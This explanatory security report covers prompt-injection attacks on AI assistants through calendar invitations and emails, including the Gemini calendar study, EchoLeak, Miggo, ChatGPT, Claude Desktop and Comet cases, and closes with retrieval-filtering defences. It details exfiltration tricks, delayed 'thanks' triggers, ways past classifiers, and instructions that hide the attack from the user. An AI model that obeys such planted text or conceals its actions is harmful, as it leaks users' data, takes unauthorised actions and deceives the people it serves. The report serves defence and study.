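| Long-term memory poisoning | Saves a note that affects later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Uses another tool belonging to the agent that read the planted text | Deleting or adding events |
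| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different agent | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching on lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on an Android phone | Locating the user, downloading a file, streaming video, leaking meetings, leaking emails, spreading a worm |

The mildest attacks changed only Gemini's replies. In one, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis and abuse instead of the week's events. In another, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it. Other attacks used Gemini's tools. When the victim asked to hear the week's events, Gemini deleted one at random. It also opened the victim's windows through a smart-home system and joined a Zoom meeting that streamed the victim's video to the attacker.

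The paper presents all 14 threats as demonstrated but describes only 11 demonstrations. For phishing, Nassi and colleagues argue that the crowdfunding link could just as easily have led to a fake sign-in page. They did not repeat the attack on Gemini's long-term memory, which they credit on their website to earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The worm, which would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them, is only a proposal. The closest demonstration leaked the subject line of one email, so a working worm would need several more steps.

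Google's known-sender setting would not stop some of the attackers the paper considers, such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where the user is.

### Actions that waited for a "thank you"

Google had designed Gemini so that only the orchestrator could start an agent. An agent that read a malicious title in the calendar therefore had no direct way to open a window.

The researchers got around this by delaying the action. They planted titles instructing Gemini to act only after the user typed a common reply, such as "thanks". The title was still in the conversation when the user thanked Gemini, so the orchestrator followed the instruction and started the smart-home agent. By then the user had received an answer and had little reason to connect the open window with an invitation.

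The attack that leaked meeting titles used two invitations and the same delay. The first invitation made Gemini put the titles of the day's events into a web address in its answer. The second made it open that address when the user said thanks. The phone's browser then sent the address to a server that recorded every request, which revealed the titles of six meetings.

If someone did this to Nadia, they would learn that her company was holding a budget review. They would not learn the rent ceiling, because the attack leaked only titles and the ceiling is in a description. Opening a web address also revealed the phone's IP address, from which the researchers could estimate the victim's location.

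### How the study scored the risk

The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The researchers got this figure by adapting a method that carmakers use to assess cybersecurity risks. They rated each threat's impact and likelihood, then looked up the combination in a table.

Each threat received an impact rating from negligible to critical in four areas: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The worst of the four became the threat's overall impact. Deleting an event is minor because the user can easily restore it. Leaking meetings is severe, and leaking emails is critical.

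They calculated the likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The table below shows the scores for a typical attack and the scores the researchers expected if an assistant used all their proposed defences.

| Factor | No added defences | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
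| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (months) |
| User's part | 2 (a frequent action, such as asking about events) | 2 (the same) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". A very likely attack with a severe impact is rated "very high" risk, and leaking meetings has this rating.

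The paper rates four of its 14 threats as critical, two as very high and four as high. Those 10 threats are 71% of the total, slightly less than the 73% it reports. Of the 11 threats that the researchers demonstrated, eight are rated high or above, which does come to 73%.

"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to prepare and trigger. The score does not account for how often the model follows the planted text or how many people are trying such attacks. The researchers recorded videos of their attacks working but did not publish success rates.

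The lower risk after mitigation is also an estimate. The proposed defences include fixed rules that check what goes into and comes out of each agent, limits on chains of tool calls, and a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside data. The researchers judged that this combination would reduce the likelihood to "unlikely" and the most serious risks to medium, but they did not build it and attack it. Their average likelihood score of 1.17 is just below 1.2, the threshold for "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and make the worst threats high risks again.

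### How Google responded

The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and, at Google's request, gave it 90 days to develop fixes. Google's reply, included in the paper, lists three main changes: Gemini would ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, remove suspicious links more reliably and use classifiers to filter out planted instructions. Google repeated the original attacks, along with many variations, and reported that the defences worked. It did not publish how many attempts it made or how many succeeded.

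Google also called the techniques "theoretical". The researchers had carried them out on the working product, although only against their own accounts.

### Private meetings copied into a new event

In *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, the security company Miggo showed another way to attack Gemini through the calendar. Its researchers put the instructions in an invitation's description instead of its title. When the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini read the relevant events, including the invitation. It then summarised all the user's meetings on a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event. The user saw only a reply saying that the time was free.

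The planted text turned a narrow question into a broad request. If Nadia had asked about the day of her planning session, the summary could have included the rent ceiling.

The attacker could read the summary only if they could see the new event, which Miggo reports was possible in many companies' calendar configurations. A colleague is more likely than an outsider to have such access. An outsider would need another way to see the event, such as being one of its guests.

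Google already had a separate language model checking for malicious prompts, but it did not stop the attack. Nassi and colleagues' event titles had imitated the markers that separate calendar data from instructions, which a filter can look for. Miggo's text read like a request a busy user might make. Summarising meetings and creating an event are normal requests, and they were harmful here only because of who made them and where the summary went.

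SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the finding on 19 January 2026, but Miggo probably ran the test several months earlier, because the planted text contained a question about Saturday 19 July, and 19 July was a Saturday in 2025. Google was strengthening its confirmation prompts around that time. Gemini still created the event without the user noticing, so either the new prompts had not reached the test account or they did not cover this action. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Google confirmed and addressed the vulnerability. Neither SecurityWeek nor Miggo describes what Google changed.

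### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, got Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out private data. Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, files and Teams chats. EchoLeak began with an email instead of an invitation, but it is relevant to any assistant that searches the inbox for meetings.

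The attacker sent one email from outside the organisation. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve it, the researchers made the email long, with sections on common workplace topics such as staff leave, and repeated the attacker's instructions in each section. When the user asked about one of those topics, Copilot could retrieve part of the email along with the company's own documents.

The instructions made Copilot find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image, which the browser then tried to load. The email had to get past several protections on the way:

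- Microsoft used classifiers to detect planted instructions. The researchers addressed the email to its human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links and images written in a less common format.
- The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of those sites belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could pass a request on to an outside server.
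- Copilot normally shows which sources it used. The email included an instruction not to refer to it.

EchoLeak could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison considers EchoLeak an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

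Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click a link, though they still had to ask Copilot a question.

SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim found the flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw received the public identifier CVE-2025-32711 in June.

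Aim's researchers give conflicting accounts of whether Copilot customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If so, the setting had a serious drawback, because Copilot would also have ignored emails from customers and suppliers.

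Google later fixed a related flaw, GeminiJack, which could expose a company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs data through Gemini Enterprise. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies it as a hazard because Google fixed it before any harm became known.

### ChatGPT and a user's inbox

In August 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. In September it added full support for MCP tools. Within days, Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, published an attack on this new support. He wrote in his post of 12 September that an attacker needed only the victim's email address, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*.

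The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions, and the victim did not have to accept it. When the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar and help them prepare for the day, ChatGPT read the invitation, searched the inbox for sensitive information and emailed it to the attacker. Of the ChatGPT, Claude and Comet attacks, this one is the most similar to Nadia's Monday morning request. It also took more data than the Gemini calendar attacks, because the assistant could read and send email.

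According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the feature used in the demonstration was available only in developer mode, and the user had to approve ChatGPT's actions by hand. A careful user could have stopped the theft. Miyamura expected most people to tire of the prompts and click "approve" without checking them, but the demonstration did not measure how often that happens.

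EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI, saying this kind of weakness was already known and also affected other companies' products. As a result, there was no fix for this specific attack. Tom's Hardware notes that ChatGPT used its built-in Google connections automatically once a user had enabled them, so a casual question about the day could bring in calendar data. Users could turn this off and choose the sources themselves.

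### Claude Desktop and code on the user's computer

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which describes an attack where a calendar event led Anthropic's Claude Desktop to run a program. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install on their own computers. They run with the user's full privileges, and some can execute commands.

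LayerX's event had an ordinary title and listed undisguised steps for downloading and running some code. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude read the event and carried out the steps using an extension that could execute commands. An attacker who can run any program on a computer can usually read its files, steal stored passwords and install other software.

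The LayerX attack is weaker evidence about summaries than the Gemini attacks are. The user had asked Claude to deal with the events, and Claude treated that as permission to follow the instructions in one of them. LayerX does not report testing a plain request for a summary. Its account also starts with the event already in the calendar, so it does not show that a stranger's invitation could get there.

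LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said that Anthropic had decided not to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic considered the flaw outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the user must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

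LayerX emphasises that the attack needed no confirmation. Both descriptions can be true if the user had given the extension standing permission. The two companies disagree about who is responsible for the consequences. Anthropic compares installing an extension to installing any other software, which users should do with care. LayerX argues that calendar text should not reach a tool that can execute commands unless the user explicitly agrees. Someone who installed a calendar extension and a command extension for separate jobs might not expect Claude to connect them.

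### Comet and files on the user's computer

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, researchers sent a meeting invitation that contained instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed those instructions and searched folders on the user's computer, opened sensitive files and leaked their contents.

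The user asked about a single meeting, so keeping requests narrow would not have helped. A user deciding whether to accept a stranger's invitation has a good reason to ask about that one event.

The researchers also used Comet to attack the password manager 1Password. If the user had installed the 1Password browser extension and left it unlocked, Comet could operate it as the user would, so the researchers did not need to break 1Password itself. According to *A Calendar Invite Was All It Took* (2026), an attacker could take over the whole vault if the user had not enabled two-factor authentication.

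Perplexity needed two attempts to fix the file leak. Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers* reports that Zenity notified the company on 22 October 2025. Perplexity released a patch in January 2026, but the researchers got around it within days, and a second patch followed on 13 February. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* describes the fix as a block in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local file addresses. This block works even if the model follows the planted instructions, as long as it covers every way of reaching the files.

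It was harder to hold one company responsible for the password attack. Zenity reports that 1Password traced the cause to the way Comet runs its agent, but 1Password still published advice on securing its extension. The Decoder notes that users had to enable some of the protections themselves, which left the default configuration exposed.

### What the attacks had in common

Each assistant behaved like David C's "confusable deputy", using permissions that the attacker lacked. With calendar tools alone, an attacker could delete a meeting or copy private details into a new event. If the assistant also had access to email, the attacker could send messages out, and a tool that ran commands put the whole computer at risk.

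An assistant that could only read the calendar and reply in plain text could not have completed any of the thefts, but it could still have shown users the abuse or investment spam from the Gemini study.

Apart from Google's classifiers, the vendors' fixes mostly limited what a successful injection could do. An attack that no longer works may therefore succeed again if the attacker rewords it or finds another way to send data out.

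The published cases include only attacks that worked. Most of the people who found them work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, and they do not report how many of their attempts failed. Several tests also used models that companies have since replaced. For example, Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, and the Gemini study used assistants built on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

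These attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, none of whom reported that criminals had used them. There is more direct evidence on this for EchoLeak, as Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. A June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also lists no exploitation.

Victims might not notice such an attack. Copilot could leave the malicious email out of its list of sources, and Gemini gave Miggo's test user a normal answer. The clearest sign of Miggo's attack was an extra event in the user's calendar.

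## How a summary can mislead without any action being taken

Nadia asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to read 20 events. Even if her assistant can only read her calendar and reply in plain text, an attacker who controls part of that summary may get her to pay an invoice, sign a lease, call a phone number or miss a meeting.

### What a false summary can contain

A false summary can take several forms, and only some of them need a planted instruction.

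| Problem with the summary | How an attacker could cause it | Does it need a planted instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| It lists a fake meeting among the real ones | Invite Nadia to "Lease renewal: final terms" | No |
| It gives a false deadline | Write in the description that she must confirm the terms by noon on Tuesday | Only to attach the deadline to someone else's meeting |
| It includes a phishing link | Ask guests to sign in at a web address before the meeting | Only to make the assistant present the link as its own advice |
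| It leaves out a real meeting | Tell the assistant not to mention Thursday's meeting with the lawyer | Usually, though a false notice that the meeting is cancelled might also work |

Nadia is least likely to notice the missing meeting. She can see a fake meeting in the summary and may wonder who organised it, but when a real one is left out, she sees nothing to question unless she remembers it or opens her calendar.

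A phishing message may also be more convincing when it comes from the assistant. Researchers at the security company Permiso found that text in an email could put fake security alerts into Microsoft Copilot's summaries. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Permiso's Andi Ahmeti, who said the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface. This is a researcher's impression, but it is plausible because people who have learned to distrust emails from strangers may still trust a tool their employer gave them. Google's Gemini has had the same weakness, both in the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues and in the email summaries described in *Hackers hunt your emails with Google Gemini* (Gülen, 2025).

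The attacker can also seek information the assistant doesn't have. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes an attack in which the assistant persuades the user to provide new private details. Nadia's calendar assistant doesn't know her passwords, but it could tell her to enter one on the attacker's website.

### A hidden instruction that changed an invoice

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint tested how completely a planted instruction could change a summary. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a simple email summariser built for the test and two versions of a message about an invoice. The versions looked almost identical in Outlook, but one also contained 472 characters of white text at zero size, nearly half of what the model received. The hidden text gave different facts, called the visible message an outdated draft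 and told the model not to mention either the draft or the notice.

Gibney decided in advance what to check, then ran each version ten times. Every summary of the clean email named the right person and gave the real deadline of 21 August. Every summary of the altered email left out both and instead gave a false date of 3 September and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real figure. None of the summaries mentioned the hidden text or hinted at a contradiction.

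Ten successes out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs were close to repetitions of a single trial. Gibney had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. The test used one message and one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with no defences. The software merged the email's headers and body into one block of text, and the model's only instruction was to summarise it. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test did not cover calendar events, whose descriptions can also contain HTML.

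Dark Reading also ran a story about false email summaries on 25 August. It probably covers Forcepoint's laboratory test rather than a separate attack on real users, judging by the summary of it in ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026).

### Hidden text in real phishing emails

Criminals hide text in phishing emails, but most of it seems to target security software. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that almost all the injections Sublime Security had seen in real emails were meant to make AI security tools classify a message as harmless.

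Hidden text doesn't always contain instructions. Microsoft (2026) searched for emails containing Unicode tag characters, which are invisible to people but readable by a model. Its detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for assistants. The senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words. The security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails that used hidden, harmless text for a similar purpose, according to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026).

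In October, two security companies reported emails that did target users' assistants, starting with Barracuda on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the email Barracuda reported, which looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment. If the recipient ignored the email, hidden instructions could make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda analysed one campaign and did not say how widespread it was, and Mascellino mentions no case in which an assistant obeyed.

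On 26 October, Sublime Security published the second report, about a campaign it had observed four days earlier. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how the attackers impersonated a cybersecurity company and sent invoices for around $88,000, typically to financial controllers. The emails included fake messages from the target company's own leaders and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also contained an instruction for AI agents, written in the same kind of invisible characters that Microsoft had been looking for.

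These reports show that attackers have begun to write for assistants as well as people. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a victim who acted on a false summary from either campaign.

Attackers may soon try the same thing with calendars. The security company Proofpoint reported in July that criminals were advertising injection tools, some for as little as $150 a month. According to Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), some of the tools targeted calendar invitations, but several techniques were still experimental and Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

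Two other Forcepoint reports on injections don't add to the evidence from real emails. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* covers real injections found on web pages. Kumar's *PromptSpy* describes a simulated email system and calls its example a concept.

### When the answer hides what the assistant did

If an assistant has tools, its answer may be the user's only clue that an attack has happened. Most tests record whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task, but not whether the user could have noticed. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures both. It calls a successful attack "covert" if the final answer does not reveal it and "overt" if it does.

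Lee and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing AI agents, which gave them 949 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. They first examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. In about 71% of the overt cases, the assistant wrote its answer right after the attacker's task. In about 68% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's request before answering. The researchers explain that the answer tends to describe whatever the assistant did last.

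They then designed an attack to exploit this. They wrote the planted text to look like a follow-up request from the user, with an instruction to complete the attacker's task before returning to the original request. The table shows the results without a defence and with Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's request before allowing it.

| Model | All successes, no defence | Covert successes, no defence | All successes, Task Shield | Covert successes, Task Shield |
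|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, but the user was less likely to notice the ones that got through. Without a defence, 47% to 80% of successful attacks were covert, depending on the model. With Task Shield, the share rose for every model, to between 74% and 96%.

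An instruction to return to the user's request also helped to conceal other attacks. One of them imitates the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Against LLaMA-3.3-70B, it succeeded covertly in 2.6% of runs without the instruction and 26.3% with it.

A long calendar might sometimes have this effect by itself. If Nadia's assistant fetches her events in two pages and follows an injected instruction on the first, it still has to fetch the second page and write the summary, so the attacker's task is no longer the last thing it did. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

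All four models are older than those in current assistants, so the rates may not apply to newer products. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer revealed the attack, and its decisions closely matched those of human reviewers on the cases they checked. Each test ended after one answer, but in a longer conversation the user might discover the attack later. An assistant that shows its working might reveal it sooner.

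### Lies that contain no instruction

In a follow-up to its invoice experiment, Forcepoint tried to mislead a summariser with a fake email thread that contained no injection or hidden text. Ahmed (2026) reported the result in September in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*. According to 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, the test covered six conditions and 60 runs, and showed that false amounts and dates could reach the summary even when the thread contained no commands for the AI.

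Injection defences don't address this problem, because detectors look for text written to control the model and training teaches the model to ignore such text. Suppose the stranger's description reads "As agreed, the new rent applies from 1 January. Please confirm by noon on Tuesday." The request is addressed to Nadia, as in many genuine invitations, and nothing in the description is addressed to the assistant. A model that resists every injection could still report the new rent and the deadline.

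The same lie could fool Nadia if she read the invitation herself, but she would then see the organiser's unfamiliar address and perhaps some odd wording. A summary can remove those clues and report the stranger's claim in the same tone as the lawyer's. Naming the organiser beside each claim would keep one of the clues. A summary won't always make a lie more convincing, since it could also leave out the attacker's link or point out that the invitation looks suspicious.

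An attacker who only sends false information has less control over the summary than one who injects instructions for the model. The first can easily add a false meeting to the summary, but would find it harder to change how it describes another meeting, such as a budget review.

### Speaking for the note-taker

An assistant that summarises past meetings may rely on notes from an AI note-taker, which transcribes a meeting and lists the decisions and tasks. Guests can shape those notes by how they speak.

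In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) use the term "AI summarization optimization" for speaking in ways that influence an AI's summary of a meeting, by analogy with the methods websites use to rank higher in search results. They expect some participants to speak in short, clear statements, repeat their main points, and talk early in the meeting or when the subject changes. Participants might also use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item". AI-generated meeting notes often have sections with those names, so a sentence that matches a heading is more likely to end up under it.

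Suppose the landlord's agent tells Nadia in a meeting, "The key takeaway is that we're aligned on the increase." Nadia has agreed only to consider it. The notes might list the increase as agreed, and a summary of the notes might omit that the claim came from the agent. A filter for outside invitations would not help, because the agent is a known contact and Nadia may have organised the meeting herself.

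Evron and Schneier cite research showing that summarisation models can rely too much on the beginning of a news article, or give extra weight to the start and end of a transcript. This makes the tactics plausible, but the essay includes no test of them, and nobody seems to have published one on a commercial note-taker. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by changing only how one participant phrases a point in a transcript, then counting how often the point appears in the notes.

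The tactics aren't new. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, commenting on the blog version of *AI Summarization Optimization* (Schneier and Evron, 2025), pointed out that speakers already used short, repeated statements to help people remember what they said. Colleagues in the room can discount a pushy speaker, but someone who reads only the notes may not know that anyone disagreed. The tactics are also hard to defend against technically because they resemble ordinary good speaking. Evron and Schneier suggest that software could give less weight to repetition and stock phrases, but this would also penalise people who use them honestly.

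Errors in the notes can have consequences long after the meeting. Evron and Schneier warn that people treat the notes as impartial evidence, and such notes have already featured in legal disputes. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a US case in which a note-taker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after a participant had left. That case did not involve manipulated notes, but if Nadia's notes wrongly say that she accepted the rent increase and nobody corrects them, the landlord could later cite them as a record of what she agreed.

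## Limiting what the assistant retrieves

If the model never receives a stranger's invitation, it can't follow instructions in the invitation or repeat a false deadline from it. Filtering the calendar first therefore works against plain lies as well as injections, because the software doesn't have to recognise either. However, it also makes the answer less complete. Developers can filter by sender, the user's response, field, date or source.

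### Why the filter has to be ordinary code

Telling the model to ignore strangers' events doesn't work, because the model has to read an event to find out whether to ignore it, and by then the attacker's text is in the context.

The model also chooses the settings for each tool call, so planted text can make it widen a narrow search. In Miggo's attack on Gemini, one invitation caused the assistant to summarise a whole day's meetings when the user asked whether they were free on Saturday.

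Ordinary code applies the same rule whatever the invitation contains. In Nadia's assistant, the steps would be:

1. The software runs the model's call to `list_events` and receives the events as structured data, with separate fields for the organiser's address and each guest's response.
2. The filter checks those fields against its rule and deletes the events or fields that fail.
3. The software adds the rest to the context, with a count of the events it removed.

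The developer has to apply the filter to every tool that returns event text. Google's calendar server also has tools for searching events and opening a single event, and either could return an event that the filter had removed.

Google's `list_events` can't select events by organiser or response, or leave out fields, so developers who use that server have to write most of the filter themselves. The Calendar API, which ordinary programs use to read Google calendars, has more settings.

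### Filtering by sender

The strictest sender filter keeps only events that colleagues organised, which would leave 14 of Nadia's 20. It would remove events from strangers, but also those from the lawyer and the other outsiders she knows. A looser filter would also keep events from outsiders she has dealt with, leaving 18.

The looser filter needs a list of people to compare organisers with, and calendar events don't contain one. The code could look up each organiser in Nadia's contacts, which Google makes available through a separate server with its own read-only permission. Only the filter needs this access, so the model doesn't have to see the contacts.

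A user who has told Google to keep unknown senders' invitations off the calendar has already partly limited what the assistant retrieves. The Calendar API has a setting called `showHiddenInvitations`, which is off by default. Its description doesn't define a hidden invitation, but the term presumably covers those that the user's settings keep out of view. A developer who turned the setting on could give the assistant invitations that the user had chosen not to see.

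Sender filters stop bulk invitations and most attacks from people the user has never met. They miss invitations that come from a compromised contact, have a forged organiser or were forwarded by a colleague under their own name. They can also fail on events that Gmail creates from emails about flights and hotels. According to Google, the organiser of such an event has been the person who received the email since May 2024, so a filter that checked only the organiser would treat a fake hotel booking as Nadia's own event. The developer can avoid this by excluding the event type `fromGmail`, which `list_events` otherwise includes.

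### Filtering by acceptance

Another filter keeps only the events that the user has accepted. Google marks the user's own entry in the guest list, and the code can read the response from that entry. An event that Nadia created for herself may have no guest list, so the filter should also keep events that she organised.

If the assistant retrieves only invitations the user has accepted, it won't read a malicious one that sits unanswered in the calendar, as in the demonstration against ChatGPT. This works regardless of the sender, so it also protects against invitations from a compromised contact until the user accepts them.

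However, people accept meetings for reasons other than trusting the text. Nadia might accept "Lease renewal: final terms" to hold the time while she finds out who sent it. The organiser could also rewrite the description after she accepts. To catch this, the software could save a fingerprint of the text when she accepts and treat the event as unanswered if the text changes.

The filter has another gap if the assistant can respond to invitations. An injection that got through once could make the assistant accept the attacker's other invitations, which the filter would then let into later summaries.

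The filter also removes many events that the user wants. Suppose Nadia has accepted 13 of the 18 events from people she knows and hasn't answered the other five. Her summary would leave out those five, which might be the most useful ones to hear about on a Monday morning because she still has to decide whether to go.

### Filtering by field

The software can keep an event but remove some of its text. If it removed every description, location and attachment, Nadia would still learn when each meeting was and what it was called. Miggo's attack would have failed, because its instructions were in a description. The rent ceiling would also stay out of the context, so an injection from elsewhere in the calendar couldn't immediately reveal it.

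Removing event descriptions is not enough, because the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues needed only event titles. The researchers say attackers can also plant text in email subjects and the names of shared files.

The titles that made the assistant delete an event and open a window were each more than 300 characters long. Cutting titles to 60 characters would have removed most of those instructions, but an attacker could write shorter ones or spread them over several invitations. A length limit also doesn't stop false information, because a false title such as "Lease renewal: final terms" has only 26 characters.

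A stricter version keeps only the time and the organiser. The organiser's display name is also free text, so an attacker could put a short instruction there. The software could instead give the model the email address or a fixed phrase such as "unknown sender". With the fixed phrase, the model receives no words the stranger wrote. The stranger still controls the time, so they can make Nadia look busy when she isn't.

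Developers can apply this version to strangers' events only. Nadia's assistant would then describe 18 meetings in full and report that she also had invitations from unknown senders for 11:00 on Tuesday and 15:00 on Thursday.

#### Permissions that remove fields

Some calendar services can withhold fields before the data reaches the assistant's software. A program using Google's ordinary interface can list the fields it wants in a setting called `fields`, according to Google's *Calendar API*. The setting limits only that response, and the program can ask for more fields the next time.

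A permission is harder to get around because the calendar service enforces it on every request. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read Microsoft 365 data, has a suitable permission called *Calendars.ReadBasic*, which lets an application read events "except for properties such as body, attachments, and extensions". Titles aren't among the named exclusions, so this permission would probably not have stopped attacks like those on Gemini. It also withholds the lawyer's event descriptions along with the attacker's.

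When a user connects an application to Google, they grant it permissions called scopes. Google advises developers to choose "the most narrowly focused scope possible". One scope in Google's *CalendarScopes* reveals only the user's availability. An assistant with only this scope could find Nadia a free hour but couldn't tell her what any meeting was about. It also couldn't call `list_events`, which needs a scope that lets it read whole events.

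Another scope covers events on "Google calendars you own". It would still include a stranger's invitation on Nadia's own calendar, because it filters by who owns the calendar rather than who sent the invitation. It would exclude only events on other people's calendars and those she subscribes to.

The user can also hide private details from the assistant. Google lets people share a calendar so that private events appear without their details. Nadia could mark the planning session as private and connect the assistant through a separate account with this limited access. The attacker's text would still reach the model, but the rent ceiling would not. If she connected the assistant through her own account, it would have her permissions and could read both.

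### Filtering by date

An assistant reads fewer events to summarise today's meetings than to summarise the week's. If four of Nadia's events are on Monday and the strangers' events are later, a Monday summary leaves out the strangers' events. It also leaves out the rent ceiling, unless the planning session is on Monday.

The Calendar API has no date limit unless the program sets one, whereas `list_events` stops at seven days by default. A developer who forgets to set a limit could retrieve years of old invitations.

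A narrow date window is a weak defence against someone who targets Nadia, because the attacker chooses the invitation's date and doesn't have to guess which day she will ask about. An invitation can repeat every day, so that one copy falls inside any window, or it can last for a month. The Calendar API returns events that overlap the window, so a month-long event would appear in a search for any day of that month.

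### Filtering by source

The developer can also limit the assistant to the calendar and leave out email and files. Google makes this fairly easy by running separate MCP servers for nine products, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar. Users can connect the calendar server alone.

Limiting retrieval keeps the assistant from reading text in the inbox, including invitations that Google kept off the calendar. It also stops the assistant from opening an attached document that an outsider has changed. If an injection succeeds anyway, the attacker can reach less. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the planted text was in the calendar but the stolen information came from the victim's email.

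The user loses details that aren't in the calendar event, such as an agenda the lawyer emailed last week. This may not matter much for a list of the week's meetings, but an assistant that can't open the agenda is less useful when the user is preparing for one of them.

Limiting the source doesn't keep out text already in the calendar, including email text that the mail program copied into an event description. Subscribed calendars are a separate source, so the filter should also control which calendars the model can read. Google's tool uses the main calendar by default, but the model can list the others and request them.

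### What administrators can exclude

Companies can set some limits for all their employees. In Google Workspace, administrators can give an AI agent access to all Google data, restrict it to certain kinds or block it altogether. Google says agents can request all the data by default. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a control center that brings AI settings together for administrators, although it marks some of them "Coming soon". Restricting an agent to certain kinds of data can keep it out of Gmail, but it can't separate the lawyer's event from the attacker's.

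Microsoft 365 Copilot is getting something closer to a sender filter, but for email. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a control that excludes emails from external or untrusted domains. Companies usually use data loss prevention (DLP) rules to stop private information from leaving. The control entered public preview in June 2026, and Microsoft now plans general release for June 2027.

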